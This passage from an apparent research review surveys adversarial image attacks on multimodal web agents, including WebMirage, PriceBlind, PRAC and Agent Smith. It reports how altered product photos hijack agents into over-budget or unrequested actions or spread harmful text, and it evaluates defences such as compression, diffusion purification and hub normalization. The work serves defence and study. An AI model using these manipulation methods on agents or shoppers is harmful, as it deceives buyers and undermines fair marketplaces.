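Wu and colleagues track this with Agent Robustness Evaluation. They represent the agent as a graph whose nodes are the web page, the agent's components and a finish point. An edge runs from each component to every component that reads its output. The policy model is the component that proposes actions.

Every edge has a weight between 0 and 1. For a single output c, such as one caption, the adversarial influence AdvIn(c) is the highest attack success that any later components could produce from c if the attacker interfered with nothing further. In a predictable environment, this is 1 if a component that obeyed c completely would reach the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. The weight of an edge e is the average over everything that passes along it:

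λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)].

Suppose that 80% of captions point to the attacker's goal and the policy model follows such captions half the time. The edge from the captioner to the policy model then has a weight of 0.8, and the edge that carries the policy model's actions has a weight of 0.4. The captioner's edge weight does not depend on how often the actual policy model follows these captions, because it is calculated for one that always does. A developer who replaces the policy model therefore has to remeasure only the edges after it.

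Some components run only part of the time. If an agent makes a second attempt in 60% of runs, no edge into that attempt can have a weight above 0.6.

### Two hundred tasks with one altered image

Wu and colleagues applied this to 200 tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. They started from tasks that a good agent had already completed, picked an image the agent had encountered during the task, and set a goal for the attacker that differed from the user's. Some goals change how the agent perceives an item, such as its colour or price. Others change what the agent does, such as adding an item to the cart or upvoting a post. A script then checks the agent's answer and the final state of the site.

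Each run begins on the page with the altered image, so the results do not measure how hard it is to get a listing onto that page. The attacker changes one image, which fills less than 5% of the screenshot, within a perturbation budget of 16/256.

| Attack on an agent that uses GPT-4o | Adversarial captions | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP attack; the agent reads the screenshot without captions | – | 10% |
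| CLIP attack; the agent first captions each image itself | 38% | 19% |
| White-box attack on a separate, open captioner | 92% | 31% |

The CLIP attack is black-box and uses the four public encoders and the objective described earlier. When the agent captioned images itself, it reached the attacker's goal half as often as it wrote an adversarial caption. With the open captioner, the ratio was only about a third. One possible reason is that the attack on the open captioner often planted orders, such as to recommend an item regardless of the user's other requirements. A policy model can refuse such orders, but a false description, such as "a white cellphone", contains no order to refuse.

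Attack success rates varied greatly among these models, which date from 2023 and 2024. The captioner attack succeeded 67% of the time with GPT-4V and 31% with GPT-4o. Across models and settings, agents that completed more of the users' tasks also tended to achieve more of the attacker's goals. An agent must be fairly capable to carry out either on a website, so a low attack success rate can reflect a lack of capability rather than resistance to the attack.

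### How a screenshot dilutes the attack

The gap between 10% and 19% probably comes from how the agent sees the photo. An agent that captions images reads each one separately, whereas a screenshot shows a small copy of the photo among other material. This fits the four-picture test described earlier, in which the CLIP attack did better with larger pictures and worse when accurate text described the original.

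The size of the altered picture affects an attack's success even when the attacker has the model's weights. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tested a white-box attack called WebMirage on pages with four pictures of equal size. Average success across five open models was 62.8% when the altered picture covered 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. They computed the attack separately for each size, so the lower success on smaller pictures can't be explained by a mismatch between the sizes used to compute and test it. The attacker has fewer pixels to change in a smaller picture.

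A thumbnail of 150 × 150 pixels covers about 2.4% of a 1280 × 720 screenshot, so the 2% result is the most relevant to a crowded results page. On real websites, WebMirage also did worst where home-service providers appeared as small photos in a dense layout. However, requests there often concerned qualities such as experience, which a photo conveys poorly.

### From the model's answer to the browser's click

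In the agents that Han and colleagues studied, a program finds and labels the clickable elements on a page. The model writes an answer that includes a label, the program extracts that label, and the browser clicks the matching element.

An attack that changes the model's answer can still fail to produce the intended action. Suppose the seller computes a photo on a page where their watch has label 3, and the photo makes the model write "click 3". If a competitor's watch has label 3 when the buyer visits, the agent clicks on the competitor's watch. The seller may also waste effort controlling text that never reaches the browser, such as the model's reasons for its choice.

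WebMirage handles the labels by rebuilding them for many simulated pages, with the photo in different positions and beside different competitors. It also traces the agent's code to find which words in an answer determine the click. This shortened the text the attack had to control from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average and raised success from 70.4% to 91.9%. WebMirage requires the model's weights and the agent's source code, so it measures the worst case rather than what an ordinary seller could achieve.

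Han and colleagues also retested the earlier approach of Wu and colleagues, counting only clicks that the browser executed. The attack succeeded between 8.9% and 15.6% of the time across four agent set-ups. On real websites, success fell to between 0% and 5.5% when the photo moved or its neighbours changed. The version they retested steers a caption or the model's written reasoning, not CLIP embeddings, and it ran on different models, so we can infer little from the retest about whether the 10% and 19% would hold up. But an attack tuned to one fixed page can evidently lose nearly all its effect when the page changes.

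The low rates may also overstate the attack's effect. Han and colleagues kept only tasks in which the agent had chosen a suitable item other than the target before the attack, but an agent whose choices vary might sometimes pick the target on a second run without any attack. This could account for part of a 10% result, though it hardly matters to a 90% result.

Once an agent had chosen the altered item, it almost never reconsidered. Using the agent program SeeAct, the five models chose that item in 90.0% of tasks and completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of tasks. Page errors, pop-ups and login requests caused most of the 265 failures between those two steps. The agent deviated on its own in 25 runs, about 0.3% of those in which it had chosen the altered item. The models were small and fairly old, and a newer agent might check its cart more carefully.

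On unrelated models, WebMirage often changed the probabilities without changing what the agent clicked. With a photo computed on Phi-3 Vision, the average probability LLaVA-1.5 gave each token of the attacker's command rose from roughly 28% to 41%, but the browser executed the command in only 4.5% of trials. Across four such pairs of models, the success rate ranged from 4.5% to 23.8%. Measuring only the model's probabilities would have made the photo look much more dangerous than it was.

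### Attacking the component that scores the options

Many agents check their work before finishing. In one design, an evaluator reads the whole run and decides whether the agent has met the user's goal. If not, it writes a comment and the policy model tries again. In tree search, the policy model proposes several actions, a value function scores them, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Both the evaluator and the value function read information from the page, so a manipulated page could also mislead these checks.

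Wu and colleagues tested each design with the captioner attack on GPT-4o. Without a scoring component, the attack succeeded 31% of the time.

| Added component | Component gets a clean caption | Component gets an adversarial caption | Only this component gets an adversarial caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, with one retry | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function, with three proposed actions | 26% | 38% | 8% |

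With a clean caption, the evaluator approved first attempts that reached the attacker's goal in 18% of tasks, down from 31%. Retries added 7 points, for a total of 25%. With an adversarial caption, the evaluator approved such attempts in 21% of tasks. It also rejected some good attempts and wrote comments that pushed the policy model towards the attacker's goal, so retries added 15 points.

Tree search has a similar weakness. The search collects actions to which the policy model assigns lower probability, so that the value function has several to score. One of these actions may serve the attacker's goal, and a manipulated value function can give it the top score. An attack on the value function alone succeeded this way 8% of the time, even though the policy model's own caption was clean.

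If each figure is computed from all 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two figures is about 4.6 points. The 5-point rise and 6-point fall with an evaluator could therefore be due to chance, although using the same tasks each time removes some of the noise. The 11- and 12-point gaps between clean and adversarial captions are less likely to be due to chance. Whether a scoring component helps thus depends on whether the attacker can mislead it too. A clean caption is hard to guarantee, because the policy model and the component that checks it normally take their input from the same page.

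Newer agents still use scoring components. *GTA1* (2025) describes an agent that samples several actions at each step and has a multimodal model pick one. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a judge compares written accounts of several complete runs, and *Agent Alpha* (2026) uses tree search. Researchers have also started to attack such judges directly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) adapts existing image attacks, from text printed over a picture to learned perturbations, to models that evaluate images. The 2024 percentages may not apply to these systems, but each system has another component that an altered image could influence.

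### Three kinds of wrong action

A successful attack can lead to very different actions. Suppose the user asks for a watch under $50.

| Outcome | Example | How the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A worse but permitted choice | The agent buys a $45 watch, although it would otherwise have chosen a better one at the same price | By learning what the agent would have bought without the attack |
| A violation of the request | The agent buys a $400 watch | By comparing the receipt with the request |
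| An unrelated action | The agent posts a review | By finding an action that nobody asked for |

Most of the attacks in the earlier sections aim for a choice that the user's request permits. PRAC, for example, promotes one of five products that all fit the request. For the other two outcomes, the altered photo must make the agent go against something the user said or carry out a different task.

### Breaking a price limit

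PriceBlind, by Qian and Kang, targets the price. Each of its 200 scenarios offers a cheap product for $10 to $50 and an expensive one for $200 to $2,000, and the main instruction is to buy the cheapest. The attack alters the expensive product's photo by at most 8/255.

It combines two aims. One is to make the model output the screen coordinates of the expensive product. The other is to weaken the link between the photo and a high price, which PriceBlind does by minimising

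1 − cos(e, c) + β · cos(e, e₀).

Here e is the embedding of the altered photo, e₀ that of the original, and c the average embedding of 500 cheap items such as pens and plastic containers. The photo's embedding therefore moves towards those of cheap goods and away from the original. On the agent Mobile-Agent-v2, the success rate was 45% with the coordinates alone, 39% with the price-related part alone, and 82% with both. The full attack reached 79% on a second agent, AppAgent.

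Those results are white-box. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded on commercial models that played no part in computing it:

| Victim | No attack | Photo computed on one open model | Photo computed on two open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 13% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 9% | 35% |

These models also date from 2024. They received one screenshot and returned one pair of coordinates, without browsing or checking out. The attacker knew where the product would appear.

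The transfer results show that the photo could make the model break a clear rule, but not necessarily that it steered the model towards one product. With only two products, a model that lost track of the prices and clicked at random would pick the expensive one half the time. All three transfer rates are below 50%. An attack that only confused the model would gain a seller much less on a page with ten listings. The 82% rate in the white-box case can't come from random clicking, so there the photo must have drawn the model to the expensive product.

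The agents' explanations are consistent with both confusion and attraction. Qian and Kang read the agents' reasoning in some of the successful attacks. In 45% of those cases, the agent acknowledged the high price but called the product a basic option or a better-value package. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attached a neighbouring product's price to the target. Qian and Kang point out that such explanations may be rationalisations.

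Giving the agent the page's text as well as the screenshot lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 52%. An agent that read only the text, and so could not be affected through the photo, chose the expensive product 13% of the time under the full attack and 8% under the version that targets only coordinates. This 5-point difference gives some idea of how much these smaller results vary for reasons other than the attack.

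PriceBlind also succeeded more often when the user's request was vaguer. In a supplementary test, it succeeded about 68% of the time when the user asked for an item "strictly under $50", 91% for "a budget-friendly option" and 95% for "the best deal". But an expensive product can be a good deal, so with the vaguest request it isn't clear that the agent broke any rule.

### Buying the wrong kind of product

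Some agents return their decisions in a fixed format that a program can execute directly. Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, tested two of these in a mock shop. Each received a command such as "buy a sweater", read screenshots and returned actions as JSON for a browser program to carry out. Each combination of model and attack had 630 trials, with a budget of 16/255.

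| Condition | Correct purchases, LLaVA-1.5 | Correct purchases, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Basic white-box attack | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| White-box attack with a random start | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| Attack computed on four CLIP encoders | 33.1% | 84.5% |

Paredes La Torre defines success as buying the targeted wrong product and reports that the CLIP attack succeeded 66.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 15.5% on Qwen2.5-VL. But these rates equal 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they count every error, including those the agent would have made without the attack. Compared with the clean runs, the attack lowered accuracy by 57 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and 14 on Qwen2.5-VL.

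The CLIP attack also has no target embedding. It pushes a photo's embedding as far as possible from its starting point, so it can stop an agent from recognising a product, but it doesn't make the agent choose a particular one. Its strong result on LLaVA-1.5 also isn't good evidence that it works on unknown models, because LLaVA-1.5's image encoder is one of the four surrogates.

Qwen2.5-VL's apparent robustness is also doubtful because both white-box attacks on it were probably weak. They did worse than the CLIP attack, although an attacker with the model's weights should do at least as well as one without them. WebMirage reached 92.5% on Qwen2-VL, an older model from the same family, and PRAC worked well on the newer Qwen3-VL.

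### Actions that nobody asked for

Making an agent take an action unrelated to its task usually requires more than an altered photo. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, made agents perform tasks outside their assigned role. Their attack alters an image to suggest the new task, adds text to the user's command and plants an instruction in a document or web page that the agent consults. This requires much wider access than a seller has, since a seller controls the listing but not the buyer's command.

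*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that showed how an unwanted behaviour might spread between agents through images. It simulated agents that chat in pairs, each with an album of up to ten images. In every round, half of the agents use CLIP to retrieve an image from their album and show it to a partner, who saves it. The researchers altered one image so that CLIP would retrieve it for almost any conversation and the agents would then produce harmful text. The image was in effect a hub, though it had to outrank at most nine others.

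Let β be the chance that an agent with the image passes it on when it starts a chat, and γ the chance that an agent loses the image in a given round, for example because newer ones push it out of the album. An agent starts a chat in only half of the rounds, so each early carrier creates about β/2 new carriers per round. The share of carriers c changes at the rate

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

If β is at most 2γ, the image dies out. Otherwise, the share of agents with the image settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For instance, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, that share would be 75%.

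In the largest simulation, nearly all of a million agents produced the harmful text within 27 to 31 rounds. To save computation, Gu and colleagues started that run with the image in 1,024 albums. Their formula implies that starting with one album would have taken at least 14 more rounds. They had access to the models' weights, and the agents always shared what they retrieved. The result is now mostly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that shared image memory can spread an attack from one agent to many.

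### Why a permitted choice is hardest to notice

When an agent buys a suitable watch within the budget, the receipt and the record of its clicks are consistent with the request. The attack may not cause any absurd purchases that would reveal it. WebMirage's altered items were often visible on pages where they didn't fit the request, but the agents chose them in only 1.8% to 3.0% of those cases. An agent's explanation can show that it misrecognized an item, as when Atlas praised the candy watch, but a buyer has no reason to question an agent that correctly describes a watch and says it likes the design.

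To detect the attack, someone has to know what the agent would have chosen without it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the same difficulty in advertising, where an observer must estimate whether a suggestion caused a purchase or the user already wanted the product. A researcher can restore the original photo and compare selection rates over many runs, but a buyer makes only one purchase and never sees the original photo.

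People notice little bias even when they make the choice themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) designated a random fifth of the e-books in a real catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book from the catalogue. Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

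| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| High placement in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in a chatbot's suggestions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion by the chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion that the chatbot tried to conceal | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

Placement had only a small effect compared with the 20% expected from random choice, which partly explains its low scores. Concealed persuasion is more informative because it doubled the rate expected by chance, yet only 14.6% of participants reported any bias. The chatbot's instructions to persuade might have shown in its wording, but an agent misled by a photo has no such instructions. A buyer who delegates the whole purchase also sees fewer alternatives than these participants did.

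Automated safety tests can also miss attacks that change which permitted option an agent chooses. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) uses GPT-5 to grade each agent run as a hijack with high-risk actions, a failure to complete the user's task, or a robust defence in which the agent completes the task normally. If an attack made an agent buy a slightly worse watch, the grader would probably record a robust defence because the agent still completed the purchase.

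## Defences and what they cost

A defence against altered listings can act on the photo, the encoder, the ranking, the agent or the marketplace. Besides stopping known attacks, it must leave honest listings readable, which researchers measure by how much accuracy the system loses on unaltered inputs. It should also withstand adaptive attacks, which attackers design with the defence in mind.

### Compression, blur and noise

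The defence that needs the least computation is to compress each image before the agent reads it. JPEG represents each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a mixture of patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Adversarial noise is often small enough to disappear in the rounding.

Seip and Hein tested compression as a defence against PRAC, their attack on the model's attention. They compressed the altered photos at quality 75, a common setting, then repeated the test with photos they had optimized to survive compression. The table gives selection rates under prompts that ask for a thought and then an action.

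| Model | Clean photo | PRAC | PRAC after JPEG | PRAC prepared for JPEG, after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

JPEG compression removed almost all of the attack's effect when the attacker had not prepared for it, and still made the attack much weaker when the attacker had. To prepare, the attacker has to compute gradients through the compression, but its rounding step has no useful gradient because the output changes in jumps. Seip and Hein replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, which recovered 44% of the lost effect on Qwen3-VL but less than 20% on GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL.

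Blur and random noise had similar effects if they were strong enough. Noise with a standard deviation of 4/255 lowered the rate on Qwen3-VL to 50.7%, and 8/255 lowered it to 20.6%. Changing the brightness had little effect.

Seip and Hein left open how much these filters would harm an agent's ordinary work. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, published in November 2026, measured this on a mock shop page and found that JPEG at quality 75 lowered performance by 4 percentage points when there was no attack. It also found that choosing a quality the attacker hadn't prepared for helps, but helps less once the attacker prepares for a wider range. On photos that contain text, with an attack budget of 8/255, an agent behind JPEG at quality 20 answered 66.9% of questions correctly when the attacks covered only qualities from 60 to 95. Adding an attack that covered qualities down to 10 lowered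 this to 57.1%.

TRAP is harder to filter out because it redraws the image instead of adding a faint layer of noise that a filter could remove. Kang and colleagues report that the attack still succeeded 100% of the time against a simple defence based on random noise. This result fits that explanation, but it is weak evidence because they do not report how strong the noise was or how it affected performance on unattacked images, and the figure uses TRAP's lenient definition of success.

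### Diffusion purification

Purification tries to remove the perturbation and rebuild the picture underneath. It first mixes the image x with random noise ε,

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a is smaller at higher noise levels. A diffusion model, trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, then reconstructs the image. The random noise should drown the attacker's pattern, while the reconstruction should restore the watch. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys details that the agent needs.

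In their PRAC paper, Seip and Hein wrote that nobody had tested purification on screens and that it would slow agents down too much. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* does test it on screens, using an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent saw a page of five products, each with a photo, price and rating, and had to pick the one the user had named. The attacker used the model's weights to alter the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, eight times PRAC's budget. Changes of that size are visible, but people still recognised the products.

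The main purifier, called DC-4, adds more noise to the 15% of the page where the model's vision encoder is most active and less elsewhere. It runs the diffusion model four times, compared with 200 in the original method. Against attacks built to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur, the agent using DC-4 chose correctly 85.0% of the time. Among the filters that need little compute and reduce accuracy on clean pages no more than DC-4 does, the best reached 40.0%. DC-4 also did better on a separate set of pages (83.2% against 44.0%) and on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (78.3% against 28.3%).

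The next table adds an attacker who knows about the defence and computes the perturbation through it. The table covers slightly more attacks, so its figures for DC-4 differ slightly from those above.

| Defence | Clean cost | Correct choices, attacker unaware | Correct choices, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+, with more noise outside the most active regions | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
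| Purification with the same noise level everywhere | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise of 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The lightweight filters nearly collapsed when the attacker knew about them. DC-4 lost 30 points against an aware attacker, but it still did better than any lightweight filter with a similar loss of accuracy on clean inputs did against an unaware one. DC-4+ looks like a good trade, since it loses 2.3 more points than DC-4 on clean inputs but gains 23 points against an aware attacker. However, the purifiers' figures in the last column are upper limits, because a longer or better attack might succeed more often. On a sample of 20 pages, tripling the length of one attack and adding a restart lowered accuracy by another 15 points with the uniform purifier and 2.5 points with DC-4. The researchers ran this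 check only on those two purifiers, so the 80.8% for DC-4+ is less certain.

In another respect, the test gave the attacker an advantage over a typical seller. The aware attacker optimized the photo using the agent's own weights and the exact page the agent would see. A seller who works from public encoders and doesn't know the neighbouring listings would probably do worse, though the study didn't test such attacks.

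#### Resizing, repetition and time

Most earlier purifiers shrink the image to 256 × 256 pixels, the size the diffusion model was trained on. This does little harm to a photo of a single large object, but it can make the small print in a screenshot hard to read. On questions about text in photos, DC-4 lowered accuracy by 35.7 points when it shrank the image, and by 4.0 points when it processed the image at full size in overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels. On shop pages, the drops were 16.5 and 3.0 points. A purifier that shrinks the page can therefore harm an agent more than many attacks would.

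The 4.0-point loss of accuracy on text also depends on purifying each image 20 times and taking the most common answer. Purification is random, so two runs on the same image can lead the agent to different answers. Averaging the accuracy of four single runs instead gave a loss of 10.8 points.

Repeated runs add delay, even with DC-4. One run took 1.41 seconds on a photo with text, so 20 runs in a row would take about 28 seconds on the study's high-end processors. A shop page needed only four runs of 1.05 seconds each, or about 4 seconds, while the original 200-step method would need three minutes for the same page. Seip and Hein's objection about speed holds for the original method but is much weaker for DC-4. Purifying 20 screens in a task would still add well over a minute, unless the agent ran the copies in parallel or purified only the pages where it makes a choice.

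Estimating an attack's location and strength to save effort didn't work on shop pages. A method that chose its noise level for each image kept accuracy at 56.7%, while a fixed level that reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount kept it at 75.0%. The estimator had trouble distinguishing smooth, coarse perturbations from ordinary picture content. Removing DC-4's map of active regions made no clear difference. Leaving the rest of the page unpurified didn't help either, because nearly all of the accuracy loss on clean images came from purifying the product photos, which are also what the attacker changes.

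The watch seller's case differs from the study, where each page had one right answer that the agent could find by recognising what a photo showed. Five similar watches differ in finer details, which purification might blur, so the loss could exceed 3 points. Purification would also probably not remove visible edits of the kind that Cherep and colleagues studied, because it targets patterns that don't belong in a natural picture, and a watch on a wrist in a café looks natural.

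### Training a sturdier encoder

Cleaning the image would matter less if the encoder ignored small perturbations in the first place. Adversarial training aims for this. At each training step it finds the worst perturbation δ within the budget and then adjusts the encoder E to reduce the damage. One version minimises

max ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖²,

where the maximum is over all allowed δ, so that no small change can move an image's embedding far. Finding δ takes several extra passes through the network at every step, which makes training much more expensive.

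Zhang and colleagues, who built the hubs that ranked first for thousands of queries, doubt that adversarial training suits search engines. They note that researchers have mostly shown such robustness on small collections of tiny pictures, whereas retrieval involves large models and detailed photos. They also argue that a retriever has to respond to small differences between images to tell products apart, and that attackers exploit the same sensitivity. This objection is serious for a shop whose near-identical products already crowd together in the embedding space. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a robust encoder and attack it, so the loss in search accuracy is unknown. Seip and Hein suggest adversarial training for open models such as Qwen3-VL but don't test it either, so it remains unproven against both hubs and attention attacks.

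Zhang and colleagues tested filtering images before they reach the encoder, using a combination of common transformations that included compression, blur, flips and changes of colour and perspective. These reduced the share of searches with a correct first result by an average of 14.1%. When the attacker included the same transformations while building a hub, the share of ImageBind searches in which the hub ranked first fell from the original 85.1% to 24.6%, which still amounts to thousands of searches for one photo.

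### Correcting the ranking for hubs

A search engine can also leave the photos alone and correct their scores. Querybank normalization, a method that researchers developed for natural hubs, keeps a bank of typical queries and records how well each item matches them. If the top result for a new query also tends to come first for queries in the bank, the engine rescales the scores. Item j, with cosine similarity sⱼ to the new query, gets the score

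exp(β · sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β · pⱼₖ),

where the pⱼₖ are the item's highest similarities to queries in the bank and β sets the strength of the correction. An item that matches everything has a large denominator and drops.

For example, suppose β is 20 and the correction uses each image's three best matches from the bank. A hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the new query and 0.42, 0.41 and 0.40 to its best matches in the bank. A genuine photo has a similarity of 0.31 to the new query and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to its best matches. The hub's corrected score is 0.22 and the genuine photo's is 1.19, so the genuine photo now ranks above the hub.

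Zhang and colleagues tested the correction on hubs whose makers hadn't prepared for it:

| Type of hub | First place without correction | First place with correction |
|---|---|---|
| General, tested on all queries | 85.1% | 0% |
| For one word, tested on queries with that word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| For one cluster of similar queries, tested on that cluster | 100% | 95.3% |

The defence kept general hubs out of first place in every search. Without any attack, it slightly raised the share of searches with a correct first result, from 48.4% to 49.9%, because the correction also demotes natural hubs. General hubs still reached the top ten in 12.2% of searches, which matters if an agent compares ten results.

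Hubs for one subject mostly escaped the defence. A photo that matches every search for watches but few others scores much like a good watch photo against a bank of general queries, so the denominator used to normalise its score stays small. A watch seller would also want this kind of hub. Adding watch queries to the bank might help, but it could also lower the ranking of a genuinely popular watch.

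The full correction also takes a lot of computation, because the engine has to compare every new item with a bank that may need to hold millions of queries. If it does this only periodically, a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update. With a variant more than 100 times as fast, general hubs ranked first in 3.3% of searches and in the top ten in 45.2%. Zhang and colleagues expect an attacker who prepared for the correction to do even better, but they didn't test this.

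A system could also combine the scores of several encoders. Hubs transferred well only between closely related encoders, so adding one closely related to the first would give little protection. The unrelated encoders that Zhang and colleagues tested were worse at search. They put a correct image first for 18.8% and 28.3% of queries, compared with about 48% for the other two, so including their scores could lower accuracy on honest listings. An attacker who knew all the encoders could also optimize one photo against them together, as Seip and Hein did with three VLMs. Neither study tested a combined ranking, so this too is only a proposal.

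### Warning the agent

The simplest way to defend the agent itself is with a better prompt. Seip and Hein tested two such prompts against PRAC. The first sets an instruction hierarchy, in which the model should follow the developer's instructions before the user's, and the user's before any in images or on web pages. The second asks the model to reflect on its choice and state whether the product is still the best one.

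| Model | PRAC without defence | With instruction hierarchy | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3% | 91.9% | 66.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.5% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| EvoCUA | 75.4% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

The instruction hierarchy did little against PRAC because the attack's photo contains no instruction. The hierarchy defines when the model should disobey text from a seller, but here the model is following only the user's legitimate request to buy a good T-shirt. The perturbation changes how much weight the model gives to one photo while it carries out that request. Filters miss the attack because there is no injected text to detect and the agent's action is an ordinary purchase.

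Reflection at least addresses the choice itself, and it helped on Qwen3-VL. But the agent still sees the altered photo when it reconsiders, and the photo can influence it in the same way. Part of the gain may also come from a general willingness to switch. Seip and Hein worded their prompt carefully because a question such as "Are you sure?" can suggest that the first answer was wrong. An agent that switches easily would also abandon some good choices on pages without altered photos.

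Defensive prompts have a poor record even when the attack does contain instructions. Wu and colleagues tested them on a GPT-4o agent attacked with false captions, many of which told it what to do. The attack's 31% success rate didn't fall when they asked the model to trust the images over the text and ignore suspicious orders, or when they told it to stop as soon as it noticed a conflict. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text first lowered the rate to 27.5%, a difference of about seven tasks in 200, which could be chance. Wu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was more robust than GPT-4V because it was trained on an instruction hierarchy, but the two models also differ in other ways.

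### Checking each image separately

A per-image consistency check worked much better on the same task, bringing the attack's success rate close to zero. The agent sends each image on the page to the VLM separately, asks for a caption, and replaces the page's caption if the two conflict. The attacker had designed the photo to mislead a separate open captioner, and it didn't mislead GPT-4o.

The attacker can respond by targeting the VLM instead. The CLIP attack by Wu and colleagues made 38% of GPT-4o's own captions false, so they put its success rate against an agent with the check at no more than 38%. They did not measure the actual rate, which may be lower because the agent may not act on every false caption. The limit also applies only to this attack on GPT-4o. Newer attacks have misled more recent models about more than half of all images, which would raise the limit accordingly.

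The check also takes many requests to the model, because each image needs its own. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 70% of pages had more than ten images. The check detects only false descriptions, so if a photo makes the agent prefer a watch that the agent still describes correctly, the captions match and the photo passes.

### Looking for the altered item

A separate model could instead search the page for signs of manipulation. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 in this role against CPS, their attack on a listing's photo and description. They told it that one of the eight items had been manipulated and asked which one. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

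| What the attacker changed | GPT-4.1 found the item |
|---|---|
| Description only | 18.5% |
| Photo only | 20.0% |
| Both | 26.0% |
| Added superlatives to the description (an older attack) | 98.0% |
| Added superlatives to the name (the same older attack) | 97.0% |

The percentages are consistent with 200 trials each, and if that is the number, even 18.5% is probably better than chance. An attacker who changes both parts of the listing gains influence but is slightly more likely to be caught than one who changes only one part. But at 26%, the detector still picked an honest seller's listing in 74% of cases, even though it could rely on a manipulated item being present. A real detector couldn't rely on that, and most of the pages it checked would be clean.

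Jiang and colleagues regard their test as an upper limit on detection because of the hint. That holds for GPT-4.1 used in this way, but not for every detector. A general VLM responds mainly to a picture's meaning, which faint noise hardly affects. A detector trained on the statistics of altered pixels might find more, until attackers optimized against it too. The near-perfect score on superlatives still shows that a marketplace could catch the crudest text attacks cheaply.

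### What a marketplace could do

Marketplaces already shrink and compress the photos that sellers upload, which will stop careless attackers but not determined ones. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* imitated this processing by halving a photo's size, compressing it at quality 75 and enlarging it again. Attacks that weren't designed to survive the processing had worked on 41 of 60 pages, and afterwards worked on only two. Attacks that were designed to survive it fell only from 37 pages to 31. A seller can easily prepare such an attack, since uploading a photo and downloading the result shows what the marketplace does to it.

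A marketplace could also purify each photo once, at upload, and give agents the cleaned copy. This would spare the agent a delay at every step and let the marketplace use a slower purifier. But the seller might download the cleaned copy and test it, so the relevant results would be those against attackers who know about the purifier. None of these studies tested purification at upload.

A short program outside the model can check a purchase against the listing's structured data. Before the agent pays, the program can compare the price field with the user's limit and refuse a $400 watch when the limit is $50. Perturbing the photo can't change that comparison. The program could also stop a purchase if the agent calls a watch a Rolex but the brand field contains a different name. The closest evidence is that PriceBlind, Qian and Kang's attack on price limits, succeeded less often when the agent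 also received the page's text. The model still made the decision in that test, so a fixed rule should do better on price, but Qian and Kang didn't test one. When there is no attack, the rule disrupts few purchases as long as the fields are accurate, but sellers often fill them in themselves.

Asking the buyer to confirm each purchase would catch similar errors, though it would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save. A buyer who sees only a suitable $45 watch has no reason to refuse it. Also showing two or three rejected alternatives might help more. Neither form of confirmation has been tested against altered photos.

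A marketplace could look for attacks that promote one suitable watch over another by keeping each seller's earlier photos, showing the old and new versions to different agents, and comparing how often they choose the item. An effect as large as PRAC's would be noticeable after roughly ten visits with each photo. The 7-point gain that Jiang and colleagues measured for altered photos on GPT-4.1 would take about 210 visits with each photo to reach two standard errors. At that threshold, about one in 40 harmless changes would appear to make agents choose the item more often.

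A better picture can also cause a rise, so before penalising a seller, the marketplace would have to check whether human shoppers responded too and have someone examine the photo. It would also have to verify sellers' identities, or a banned seller could return under another name. The scheme is a proposal, and it fails for a new listing whose first photo is already altered, since there is no earlier version to compare it with.
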